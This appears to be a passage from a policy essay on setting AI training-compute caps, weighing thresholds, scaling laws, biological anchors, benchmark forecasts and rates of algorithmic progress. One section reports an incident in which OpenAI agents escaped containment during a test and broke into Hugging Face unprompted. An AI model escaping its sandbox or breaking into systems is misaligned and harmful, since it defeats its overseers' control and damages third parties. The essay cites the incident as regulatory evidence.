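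### Anthropic's case for a 10^25 threshold

Anthropic supported California's SB 53, which has a threshold of 10^26, as a starting point, but since June 2026 it has recommended a regulatory threshold of 10^25. Anthropic (2026) would apply the lower threshold only to developers that also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These developers would have to test their models for catastrophic risks, publish the results and bring in independent evaluators. The proposal is a reporting threshold with strong duties rather than a hard cap, because training above 10^25 would remain legal.

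McCandlish argues that a threshold of 10^26 misses some highly capable models. According to IT之家, McCandlish cited an incident involving Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that the rules did not cover because they used this threshold. McCandlish also expects a lower threshold of 10^25 to affect Anthropic more than most competitors. The company believes it trains more efficiently, so more of its models probably fall between 10^25 and 10^26. A company is more credible when it asks for rules that would restrict it more than its rivals, although nobody outside Anthropic can verify that it trains more efficiently.

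In October the technology investor David Sacks objected to a draft bill, written by Anthropic, that would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems. He argued that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" and hurt startups (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). The number of such models is growing, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's 10^25 figure by the end of 2028.

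Under Anthropic's June framework, though, a startup above 10^25 would have no new duties until its revenue or research spending became very large. Sacks's objection is stronger against a hard cap. Whoever writes a cap can't easily exempt small companies, because a dangerous model is equally dangerous whatever its developer earns.

Anthropic's threshold of 10^25 also suggests that a cap at GPT-4's level may be too high. The threshold is half the usual estimate of GPT-4's training compute. Anthropic bases its scope on "our current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models", and warns that these requirements may fall. If Anthropic is right, developers using 2026 methods may be able to train a dangerous model with less compute than OpenAI used for GPT-4, even though few people now consider GPT-4 itself dangerous.

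### Whether GPT-4 is a safe anchor

The 2023 letter offered no evidence that GPT-4 was safe. The public had been using the model for eight days when the letter appeared, and its signatories warned that contemporary systems were already "becoming human-competitive at general tasks". They chose GPT-4 as the limit because it was the most powerful model available, so the limit reflected how far AI development had progressed. PauseAI adopted the same limit a year and a half later without adding an argument for it.

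The choice is easier to defend now than it was then. People have used GPT-4 and models like it for more than three years, and no catastrophe has followed. This is partly because OpenAI kept the weights private and could block users who misused the model, whereas a cap would let anyone train to the same level and publish the result. But developers have released the weights of stronger models, including DeepSeek-V3, since the end of 2024, which provides about two years of experience without such control.

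An argument that doesn't assume GPT-4 is safe may be more persuasive. Many copies of models at its level already exist, and a cap on new training would not remove them. One more model of the same ability adds little danger, while forbidding it would deprive developers and users of some benefit. On this view, the anchor should be the strongest model with public weights, because such a model can no longer be recalled. That would justify a level somewhat above GPT-4's, but not one set by the newest closed models, which their developers can still withdraw and which have a safety record of only months.

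Some advocates of a strict cap would reject this reasoning. They fear that people will find ways to make existing models more dangerous, by training them further or connecting them to tools, and that each additional model gives those people more to work with. GPT-4's long record only partly addresses this concern, since it mostly covers the model as OpenAI trained and served it in 2023.

### Whether equal compute gives equal capability

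The link between compute and capability is the weakest part of the method. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* treats compute as corresponding to performance "with occasional surprising leaps". This is a fair description of models trained with similar methods at about the same time, but it fails badly across several years. DeepSeek surpassed GPT-4 with about a sixth of GPT-4's estimated compute. Some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 are far more capable than GPT-4, yet used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is less than five times GPT-4's compute.

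Kaplan expects the gap to widen. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a detailed account in Chinese, Kaplan thinks a developer could in future stay at the frontier without any single training run above 10^26, even if it placed no limits on the speed of its own research. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because developers need large amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. The running example's counting rule would include synthetic data and reinforcement learning in a model's total but leave out most experiments. A laboratory with a lot of hardware could therefore use most of it to find better methods, then apply them in a final run that complied with the cap.

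Two developers can also get different results from the same compute in the same month. If Anthropic is right about its own efficiency, a cap at any level would leave it with better models than its competitors. Post-training adds variation too. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities.

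A cap has to hold for the developer who uses compute most efficiently, so averages are of little help. In the running example, the regulator needs to know what that developer could train with 2 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 January 2027. The anchor shows only what OpenAI could train with that amount in 2022, when it pretrained GPT-4.

A regulator could reduce one source of error by anchoring the cap to a model whose developer has published the necessary details. DeepSeek disclosed V3's active parameters and training tokens, so anyone can calculate its pretraining compute without relying on a leak. V3 is also newer than GPT-4, so its compute reflects better methods. Because V3 is the stronger model, its 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP was more than enough to reach GPT-4's level by the end of 2024, although a full count would have to include any teacher models that helped train it.

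The running example nevertheless starts from GPT-4, because the cap is meant to hold capability at GPT-4's level. The starting figure is 2 × 10^25 FLOP, with a plausible range of 10^25 to 4 × 10^25. A developer with 10,000 H100s running at 50% utilisation would use that much compute in about 47 days. The figure is certainly too high as a cap for 2027, because developers have spent more than four years learning to do more with the same compute.

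## Estimating the compute a dangerous capability needs

A regulator can also estimate how much compute a developer would need to train a model too dangerous to allow, and set the cap below that. To make the estimate, the regulator names the dangerous capability, links it to something measurable in existing models, and extrapolates to the compute at which the capability should appear.

The first step is to choose a dangerous capability, usually automated AI research, help with biological weapons, or superintelligence. Automated AI research is the easiest of these to measure, because much of it consists of tasks that evaluators can set and mark, such as writing training code or running an experiment. People fear it because AI systems that build better successors could advance faster than anyone can check them.

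A model's ability to help with biological weapons is harder to measure, since nobody can safely test the whole process, and a specialised model might gain this ability with far less compute. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump later revoked, set a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations for general models but only 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Heim and Koessler also caution that some low-compute models could pose significant risks. Superintelligence is the hardest of the three to estimate, because no example exists and any estimate must extrapolate well beyond the data.

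### What a scaling law predicts

The usual tool for extrapolation is a scaling law for pretraining loss. Loss is a model's average surprise at the next token of unseen text, so a lower loss means better prediction. DeepMind's Chinchilla experiments in 2022 led to this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is again the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. The two fractions are the loss from limited model size and limited data, and they shrink as N and D grow. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. DeepMind's fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

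A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data, since C ≈ 6ND. With the best choice, the formula reduces to one that depends on compute alone:

L ≈ 1.69 + 1070/C^0.1535

This exponent is nearly the same as the one Pistillo and Villalobos use, but it applies only to the part of the loss above E. That part falls by about 30% with each tenfold increase in compute, while the total loss falls much more slowly. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP should have a loss of about 1.91, and one trained with 10^27 FLOP a loss of about 1.77. The whole range of proposed caps therefore corresponds to a difference in loss of 0.14.

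These numbers do not indicate which model could help someone make a weapon. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a fall of 0.05 might come from better predictions of chemistry papers or of football reports. Loss also depends on the test text and on how the developer divides it into tokens. As Kaplan points out, pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the stage at which models learn to solve science problems and write code. A regulator who wants to use the formula has to relate either loss or compute itself to performance on the tasks that matter.

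### Imitating a human expert

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, judge a model's competence by how well it imitates people. They assume that if an expert can't tell a model's work from a competent person's, the model is at least as competent as that person. A model that could write whole scientific papers indistinguishable from real ones could therefore do the intellectual work of writing them. A model can also be competent without imitating people, as when a program plays excellent Go in a style that no human would use.

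A model's k-performance is the average number of samples a judge needs to reliably distinguish the model from a human expert. For example, a chess program might have a k-performance of 250 moves against a grandmaster judge. Few games last that long, so the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. For language models, the samples are tokens.

The link to loss comes from information theory. A model's loss equals the inherent unpredictability of human text plus a term called the KL divergence, which measures how much evidence each token gives an ideal judge that a model wrote it. If E is the inherent unpredictability, the divergence is L − E. Suppose the judge starts at even odds and stops on reaching 90% confidence either way, which means odds of nine to one. The average amount of evidence needed is about 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76, so

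k ≈ s × 1.76/(L − E)

The "slowdown" factor, s, accounts for human judges noticing less than an ideal judge would. If s is 50, a person needs 50 times as many tokens as an ideal judge does.

Barnett and Besiroglu then estimate the training compute for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They asked colleagues at Epoch AI for values of s and k and averaged the answers. The central 70% of the resulting distributions runs from about 10 to 289 for s, and from 3,129 to 141,714 tokens for k. The medians are about 53 and 21,000. To reach k = 21,000 with s = 53, a model must bring L − E down to about 0.0045, and the Chinchilla formula then gives

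C ≈ (1070/0.0045)^(1/0.1535) ≈ 10^35 FLOP

This estimate is a hundred million times the highest proposed cap, but it is very uncertain. Because the scaling law's exponent is small, inverting the law raises every error to the power 6.5, so doubling k multiplies the compute by about 90. If s and k vary independently, the central 70% of the compute distribution runs from about 10^28 to 10^42 FLOP.

The distribution gave some probability to amounts of compute that developers had already used. Barnett and Besiroglu lowered that probability because no transformative AI had appeared, but found no fully principled way to do so. They call the results highly preliminary.

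The estimate also depends on the constants in the scaling law. In 2024 Besiroglu and other researchers refitted the Chinchilla data and obtained different values. With those values, the same medians for s and k give about 3 × 10^32 FLOP, several hundred times less. The refit also raised E from 1.69 to 1.82, a change almost thirty times as large as the gap of 0.0045 that the model is supposed to reach. E is the limit that one type of model approaches on one dataset, and it may not be the unpredictability of human text. A different type of model might have another limit.

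The greater difficulty in using this method to set a cap is that it gives an upper bound on the compute needed. The *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (2023) describes its output as a conditional forecast of the most compute that transformative AI would need. Even if 10^35 FLOP were certainly enough, 10^26 might also be enough. Someone setting a cap needs to know how little compute could be dangerous, but estimating the compute needed to imitate human experts doesn't give a lower limit.

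### Brains and evolution as yardsticks

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report on AI timelines makes six comparisons, or "biological anchors", between AI training and natural processes that produced intelligence. Cotra assumes that if a certain amount of computation was enough for a human brain to learn or evolve, a similar amount, after adjustments, might be enough to train transformative AI.

The smallest anchor is the computation a brain does during one person's upbringing. If a brain does the equivalent of 10^15 FLOP/s, it does 10^24 FLOP in 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years. The largest anchor is the computation done by all our ancestors' nervous systems since they first had neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. Three anchors in between assume an artificial network that computes at about the speed of a brain, and differ in how long the network must work on a task before it gets useful feedback. The remaining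 anchor uses the size of the human genome as a guide to the number of parameters.

Cotra combined the six into one distribution, which Barnett and Besiroglu say spans more than 20 orders of magnitude. They consider it complex and hard to test, because its only forecast is of when human-level AI will arrive, with no earlier predictions to check.

A regulator could use the anchors to support almost any cap. The lifetime anchor matches MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP before any adjustment, while a cap set at the evolution anchor would permit every training run that anyone can now afford. Cotra gave the lifetime anchor little weight, but a cautious regulator cannot dismiss it, because even a small chance of danger at 10^24 FLOP would be a reason for a low cap. The anchors are also weak evidence about specific dangers, such as help with weapons, because the amount of computation a brain does in a lifetime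 doesn't indicate when a model will be able to explain how to grow a virus.

### Forecasting benchmark scores

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, connect compute to capability more directly. A forecaster plots the scores of models with known training compute against the logarithm of that compute and fits an S-shaped curve, since scores cannot go below zero or above 100%. The forecaster then finds the compute at which the curve crosses a score considered dangerous.

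*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale et al., 2025) compares this one-step method with a two-step method, which first predicts a general measure of ability from compute or release date and then predicts the benchmark score from that measure. One such measure, PC-1, summarises what a model's scores on many tests have in common. Another is an Elo rating, as in chess, based on which of two models' answers people prefer. The intermediate step helps when few models have been tested on the hard benchmark, because many more have been tested on easier ones.

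Pimpale and colleagues made their main forecasts by predicting Elo rating from release date, and then benchmark score from Elo rating. They predicted that by early 2026 the best AI agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, and that agents with simpler supporting software would solve 54%. The best published scores at the end of 2025 were about 80%, so the forecast was slightly too high but good for its purpose.

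A forecast based on dates is of little use for setting a compute cap because it combines the effects of several changes. Between 2023 and 2026, developers used more compute, but they also found better methods, cleaned their data and did more reinforcement learning. A regulator needs a forecast based on compute to separate these changes and estimate what would happen if compute stopped growing while everything else continued.

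Choosing which score counts as dangerous also takes judgement. Nobody has established that a model scoring 90% on a coding test can automate AI research. Benchmarks may also become useless before the danger appears, since models tend to reach the maximum score within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's account of its own use of AI, reports that AI systems could reproduce the results of published research about 20% of the time on a test called CORE-Bench in 2024, and had saturated the test fifteen months later. Better models then score about the same, so the scores can no longer be used to predict what more compute will make possible.

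### Combined indices

An index can avoid this ceiling by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. The Epoch Capabilities Index estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. The size of a point on the index depends on the statistical model and the benchmarks included, so a rise from 120 to 130 may not be the same improvement as a rise from 140 to 150.

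Epoch AI's scores show that compute predicts capability poorly across several years. In the table below, the compute figures for GPT-4 and Grok 3 are Epoch's estimates. The others are 6 × active parameters × training tokens (6ND), based on the developers' published counts, and exclude post-training.

| Model | Release of the scored version | Pretraining compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
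| Google's PaLM 540B | April 2022 | 2.5 × 10^24 | 115 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Falcon-180B | September 2023 | 3.8 × 10^24 | 111 |
| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 125 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 128 |
| xAI's Grok 3 | April 2025 | above 10^26 | 139 |
| Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 3.0 × 10^24 | 145 |

A forecaster in 2023 who drew a line through PaLM and GPT-4 would have predicted a gain of about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute, and a score of 145 at about 7 × 10^26 FLOP. A Moonshot model reached 145 with less than 1/200 of that compute in pretraining. Two models are a crude basis for a trend, but adding Falcon-180B would not have helped, since it used more compute than PaLM and scored lower.

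Extrapolating a compute trend assumes that developers will keep using the same methods and kind of data. Moonshot used a sparse model, better data and reinforcement learning that taught the model to reason at length before answering. A trend line drawn through data from 2022 and 2023 does not reflect these changes. If other models' outputs also helped, the model's pretraining compute total would not reflect that help.

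The index's growth over time also changed suddenly. Epoch AI finds that the best score rose almost twice as fast in the two years after April 2024 as in the two years before. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the highest score among such models has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for other models. Epoch AI found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures of progress it examined. The measures are not independent, since several depend on similar tests, but a forecaster who fitted a trend to any of the three before 2024 would probably have expected slower progress than occurred.

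One way to link an index to danger is to convert its scores into the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. A statistician's blog post, *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, does this for two Claude models using Anthropic's version of the index. A task that takes a person two days is easier to relate to automated research than a score of 150. The conversion has to use the same version of the index throughout. According to *Epoch AI*, an online reference page about the group, Anthropic adds hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

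### How the forecasts have fared

Short-range forecasts from recent models have been more accurate than long-range ones, but even a simple trend in task length greatly underestimated progress over two years. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 3 could complete software tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, and the trend at the time was a doubling every seven months. At that rate, models would have been able to complete tasks of about 43 minutes by March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks of 12 hours, almost 17 times as long. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at about four months.

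The imitation method has not failed in the same way, because it gives an upper bound, and models could succeed with much less compute without contradicting it. But the bound seems very loose, judging by recent models. With the median slowdown of 53 and the original Chinchilla constants, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP should be able to write about 860 tokens, or roughly a page and a half, before an expert identifies it as a model. Models trained with about that much compute can already carry out software projects that take a person hours, so models evidently become competent at valuable work well before they can imitate human writing perfectly.

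Nobody can check the biological anchors against outcomes yet, because AI has not transformed the world to the extent that Cotra's definition requires. But Cotra's median date for transformative AI moved from about 2050 in the 2020 report to about 2040 two years later. AI's growing role in research since then makes the low anchors more plausible than they seemed in 2020, and the evolution anchor less relevant.

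These forecasts are also about different things. Barnett and Besiroglu bound the compute for a model that can imitate experts over long texts, Cotra estimates the compute for transformative AI, and a benchmark curve covers one set of tasks. So some of their disagreement would remain even with perfect data, and averaging them into a single estimate of the dangerous amount of compute would falsely suggest that they agree.

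### The bound from existence

Existing models can provide an upper limit on the compute a capability needs, without any scaling law. If a model trained with C FLOP has the capability, then the capability needs at most C FLOP, and a cap at C would be too high to prevent it.

This reasoning requires only a reliable figure, or at least an upper limit, for the model's compute and evidence that the model has the capability. The bound can fall later as methods improve, but it cannot rise unless developers forget what they know. The bound does not show how far below C the true minimum lies, so a regulator still needs a safety margin.

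The compute estimate must include everything that the cap would count. If a small model learned from a much larger teacher, its own training run does not show that a developer could reach the same capability without the teacher. The estimate also needs evidence that the model has the dangerous capability. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make biological or similar weapons. That is a good reason for caution, but it does not demonstrate the capability, and Anthropic has not published the model's compute.

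For models released in 2026, the best evidence is Anthropic's disclosure that a Claude model advanced the frontier that year with less than 10^26 FLOP. That model must have matched or beaten the best models of late 2025 on at least some measures. So 10^26 FLOP is enough for roughly the abilities of the late-2025 frontier, with the usual doubt about the compute used to train teacher models. It is hard to draw more specific conclusions because the disclosure doesn't name any models.

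| Demonstrated capability | Model | What is known about its compute | Resulting bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software tasks of about 1.5 hours | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Below 10^26 FLOP, according to Anthropic | 10^26 FLOP |
| Software tasks of about 12 hours | Claude Opus 4.6 | Probably below 10^26 FLOP | Probably 10^26 FLOP |
| Optimising AI training code far faster than a person | Claude Mythos Preview | Undisclosed | None |

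The "probably" for Opus 4.6 comes from Nesov, who concludes in a reply to backslashN that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are the large Claude models most likely to fall below 10^26.

### Automated research and the Hugging Face incident

The most striking evidence of automated research comes from Mythos Preview, a model whose training compute is not known. Anthropic asks each new model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times as fast. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about three times in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved about 52 times in April 2026.

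In another test, Claude agents studied whether a weaker model can supervise the training of a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and recovered 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best that the strong model could do. The agents recovered 97% in 800 combined hours of work, which cost about $18,000 in computing. Their method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and how to score it.

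If Mythos Preview took more than 10^26 FLOP, as Nesov thinks likely for the largest Claude models, a cap of 10^26 might still have prevented these results. In reply to backslashN's worry that Anthropic's disclosure undermines international agreements based on compute, Nesov gives a hypothetical calculation for a later model, Fable 5.0. If it needed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and methods that became available in 2026 make training three times as efficient, a developer could now match it with 10^26. Both the 3 × 10^26 figure and the threefold gain are guesses. Whether the disclosure undermines such agreements depends on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

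Experts also disagree about how much research these systems have already automated. METR (2026), an independent group that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that covers AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, METR said that a staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and question framing, and that the argument did not consider that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it.

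METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on extensive access to the company, but outsiders can check little of it because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A regulator would conclude from the assessment that AI R&D has not been fully automated, but might conclude that it has greatly accelerated. A regulator who defines the danger as a large acceleration rather than full automation would need a lower cap.

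Cyberattacks provide another possible bound. In 2026, OpenAI agents escaped containment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, the incident that McCandlish cited against the 10^26 threshold. If the models were indeed trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, a cap at that level would not prevent models from breaking into a major technology company without anyone telling them to.

The Hugging Face incident is a warning about capability, but it does not yet give a reliable bound on compute because the public evidence does not establish how much compute was used to train the model involved. Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* reports that OpenAI described the model as an internal research prototype that it never meant to release, but gives no compute figure. Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports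 that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. That could refer to compute, but SB 53 also makes some incidents reportable only if they cause death or injury, so the state may have meant the harm. OpenAI could resolve the question by disclosing the prototype's training compute.

### The bound for GPT-4's level

In the running example, the capability to prevent is anything beyond GPT-4, and the bound from existence is much firmer. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch's index, and even the low end of its uncertainty range, 142, is well above the high end of GPT-4's, 133. Moonshot pretrained it with 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Even if post-training used the same amount again, the total would be less than a third of the 2 × 10^25 FLOP that OpenAI probably used for GPT-4.

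DeepSeek-V2 suggests an even lower bound. In May 2024 it matched GPT-4's score to within a point with about 10^24 FLOP, a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. The match is approximate, because both scores have wide uncertainty ranges and an index of benchmark results misses some of what people valued in GPT-4. But the example cap takes effect more than two and a half years after DeepSeek-V2's release, and a developer using the methods of January 2027 could probably reach GPT-4's level with less than 10^24 FLOP.

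## Correcting the figure for better algorithms and revising it over time

To correct an old model's training compute for better methods, a regulator needs to know how fast training becomes more efficient. If it becomes g times as efficient each year, the compute needed to match the anchor after t years is

equivalent compute = C / g^t

where C is the compute that the anchor's developer originally used. In the running example, C is 2 × 10^25 FLOP and t is 3.8 years, from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to January 2027. A yearly gain of 3 gives 3^3.8 ≈ 65 and a cap of about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. A yearly gain of 6 gives 6^3.8 ≈ 906 and a cap of about 2 × 10^22. Doubling g therefore lowers the cap by a factor of 14, so an error in g matters far more than the factor-of-two doubt about GPT-4's compute.

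DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model, released in January 2025, shows why the cap needs correcting. Training it took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, including the pretraining of its base model, V3. R1 is much better than GPT-4 but took about a fifth of the compute, so a cap left at GPT-4's compute would allow it. Both corrected caps would prohibit it, since its compute is 13 times the higher cap and about 180 times the lower one.

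### Estimates of the yearly gain

The most widely used figure for algorithmic progress, about 3x per year, comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of 230 models from 2012 to 2023. The study fits one scaling law to all the models and assumes that efficiency grows at a steady rate. It estimates that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2x to 6x per year.

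The fit assumes that all developers have equally good methods on any given date. Anson Ho, who led the study, calls this assumption clearly false in Epoch AI's February 2026 essay *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho also accepts that correcting for it could make the estimated growth up to nine times slower.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. They placed 179 models on the scale behind the Epoch Capabilities Index and described each model's capability as

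capability = k × ln(compute) + b

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the developer's methods and data. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a generation share a training recipe and differ mainly in compute. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models of each date, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives

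g = e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of k, the yearly gain from better algorithms, is the weak point because it rests on only twelve models. The first two Llama generations imply yearly gains of 5 and 4, while Llama 3.1 implies 20, and the full range of uncertainty is 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9. That version suits a cap better because it follows the most efficient developers.

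The highest estimate comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). "Catch-up" means reaching a capability that someone else has already reached. MIRI chose a score on an index of ten benchmarks, identified each model that reached it with less compute than any before, and measured how fast the compute required fell. It repeated this for scores across the index and got a weighted average of about 60× per year and a median of 16×. Results for individual scores ranged from 2× to almost 30,000×. After considering other evidence, MIRI's overall estimate was 20× per year, with an 80% range from 2× to 200×.

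One critic replied that a method with such scattered results is unreliable. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them with the benchmarks in mind, or because they reason at length before answering. The critic first attributed the high average to two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, but conceded the point after a rerun without them still gave an average of 44. The two sides ended up with similar forecasts of how far the compute needed to match one of DeepSeek's 2025 models would fall in a year. The critic predicted a factor of about 13 and MIRI a factor of 20.

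Algorithmic efficiency can't have improved 60-fold a year for long at GPT-4's level. Over 3.8 years, that rate would cut the training compute needed from 2 × 10^25 FLOP to about 3.5 × 10^18, or two hours on a single H100. In early 2026, nanochat, a highly optimised small model, needed 24 H100-hours to match GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. MIRI's data for roughly GPT-4's level give an 8.6-fold yearly gain between March 2023 and July 2025.

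| Estimate | Yearly gain | Compute for GPT-4's level in January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 | 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 | 2 × 10^22 FLOP |
| MIRI, roughly GPT-4's level | 8.6 | 6 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Ho and colleagues, best methods | 9 | 5 × 10^21 FLOP |
| Epoch AI, best guess including post-training | 10 | 3 × 10^21 FLOP |
| MIRI, median | 16 | 5 × 10^20 FLOP |
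| MIRI, weighted average | 60 | 3.5 × 10^18 FLOP |

Anson Ho's own best guess is a tenfold gain per year, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. Ho finds this hard to reconcile with how little the algorithms have changed. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain implies a millionfold improvement between two fairly similar designs. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the gain. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute.

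*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay from 2026, argues that the core learning algorithms have improved only about tenfold since 2018, or about 30% a year, apart from the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models. It attributes the rest of the progress to better data, distillation and engineering that makes chips run faster. Its author admits to having no experience of training language models. A reply, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, points to three model families trained without distillation, one of which reached the same score on a common-sense test with a tenth of the others' compute. But that family, DeepMind's Gopher, was the oldest of the three, so the comparison is better evidence that developers differ widely in efficiency than that methods improve quickly.

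The cause of a gain matters for a cap because only some gains reduce the number of operations that the law counts. Keeping chips busier shortens a run without changing its FLOP total, so it doesn't belong in g. Better data belongs in g because it reduces the FLOP needed. Distillation belongs only if the law ignores the teacher's training. The law in the running example counts that training when the teacher supplied a substantial share of the data, so part of the fast catch-up that MIRI measured would help only a developer who broke the rule by hiding the teacher.

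### Gains that appear only in large runs

All these estimates assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption by writing the gain as a function of compute, f(C). If an old method reaches a given loss with C operations, the new method reaches it with C/f(C).

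Researchers trained small Transformers and small LSTMs, an older kind of network, and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 6-fold at 10^15 FLOP to 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolating to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a typical scale for notable models in 2023, they estimated a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers. By contrast, the later refinements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten in total, and by about the same proportion at every scale they tried.

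Together, the algorithmic changes studied account for a 3,360-fold gain in training efficiency between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.1-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla finding that developers should train on more data relative to model size, both of which matter more in larger runs. For small runs, the total gain was less than 100-fold. These figures are uncertain because the largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data and reinforcement learning.

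If Gundlach and colleagues are right, a g measured on ever-larger models overstates how much a developer can reduce the compute needed for a small run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson 2026) gives an invented example in which sparse models cut the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP but by a factor of 4 at 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who measured the factor of 4 and applied it to a cap of 10^20 FLOP would set the cap almost four times too low.

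Davidson nevertheless thinks the effect is small when compute merely stops growing. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026, and that its 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the second model. The measured gain is 3.3-fold. If the company tried its 2026 methods at the 2025 scale, it might find a 2.5-fold gain. The difference is modest because compute grows only threefold between the two models.

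This reassurance applies to a freeze, not a deep cut. The corrected caps are 65 and 906 times below GPT-4's compute, and even further below the largest runs of 2026, so methods tuned for those runs may lose much of their value. However, MIRI's data show gains of about 9- to 11-fold a year even at modest capability levels, where models are small. Better data and distillation probably explain why small models have improved faster than the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest.

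### Whether a cap slows the search for better methods

A cap could also reduce g by making improvements harder to discover. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models this with an equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

The growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^β, where A is the efficiency of current methods, E is the compute that researchers use for experiments, and β and λ are positive constants. If E stays constant, growth slows as A rises, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Keeping the growth rate steady therefore requires more and more compute for experiments.

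In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025), Barnett, who works at MIRI, estimated the size of those experiments. He listed 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and added up the compute reported in the original papers. The Transformer took only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP, on one machine with eight chips. A quarter of the innovations needed a negligible number of operations, often because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

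Limiting researchers to either the compute that OpenAI used for GPT-2, about 2 × 10^21 FLOP, or eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the 36 innovations. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. However, among innovations that needed more than negligible compute, the compute required grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that trend continued, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP by 2028, and a cap at that level might then slow progress.

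The study omits failed experiments, secret methods and later tests at larger scale, so it understates how much compute the discoveries took. It also assumes that researchers would not adapt to a cap, although they could run smaller experiments and stop unpromising ones earlier. Barnett gives each innovation equal weight, whether it cut compute by 5% or by a factor of 100, while Gundlach and colleagues find that a few large changes produced most of the gain. The two results are compatible, because researchers could have invented the Transformer under a very low cap but might not have realised how much it would help in large runs.

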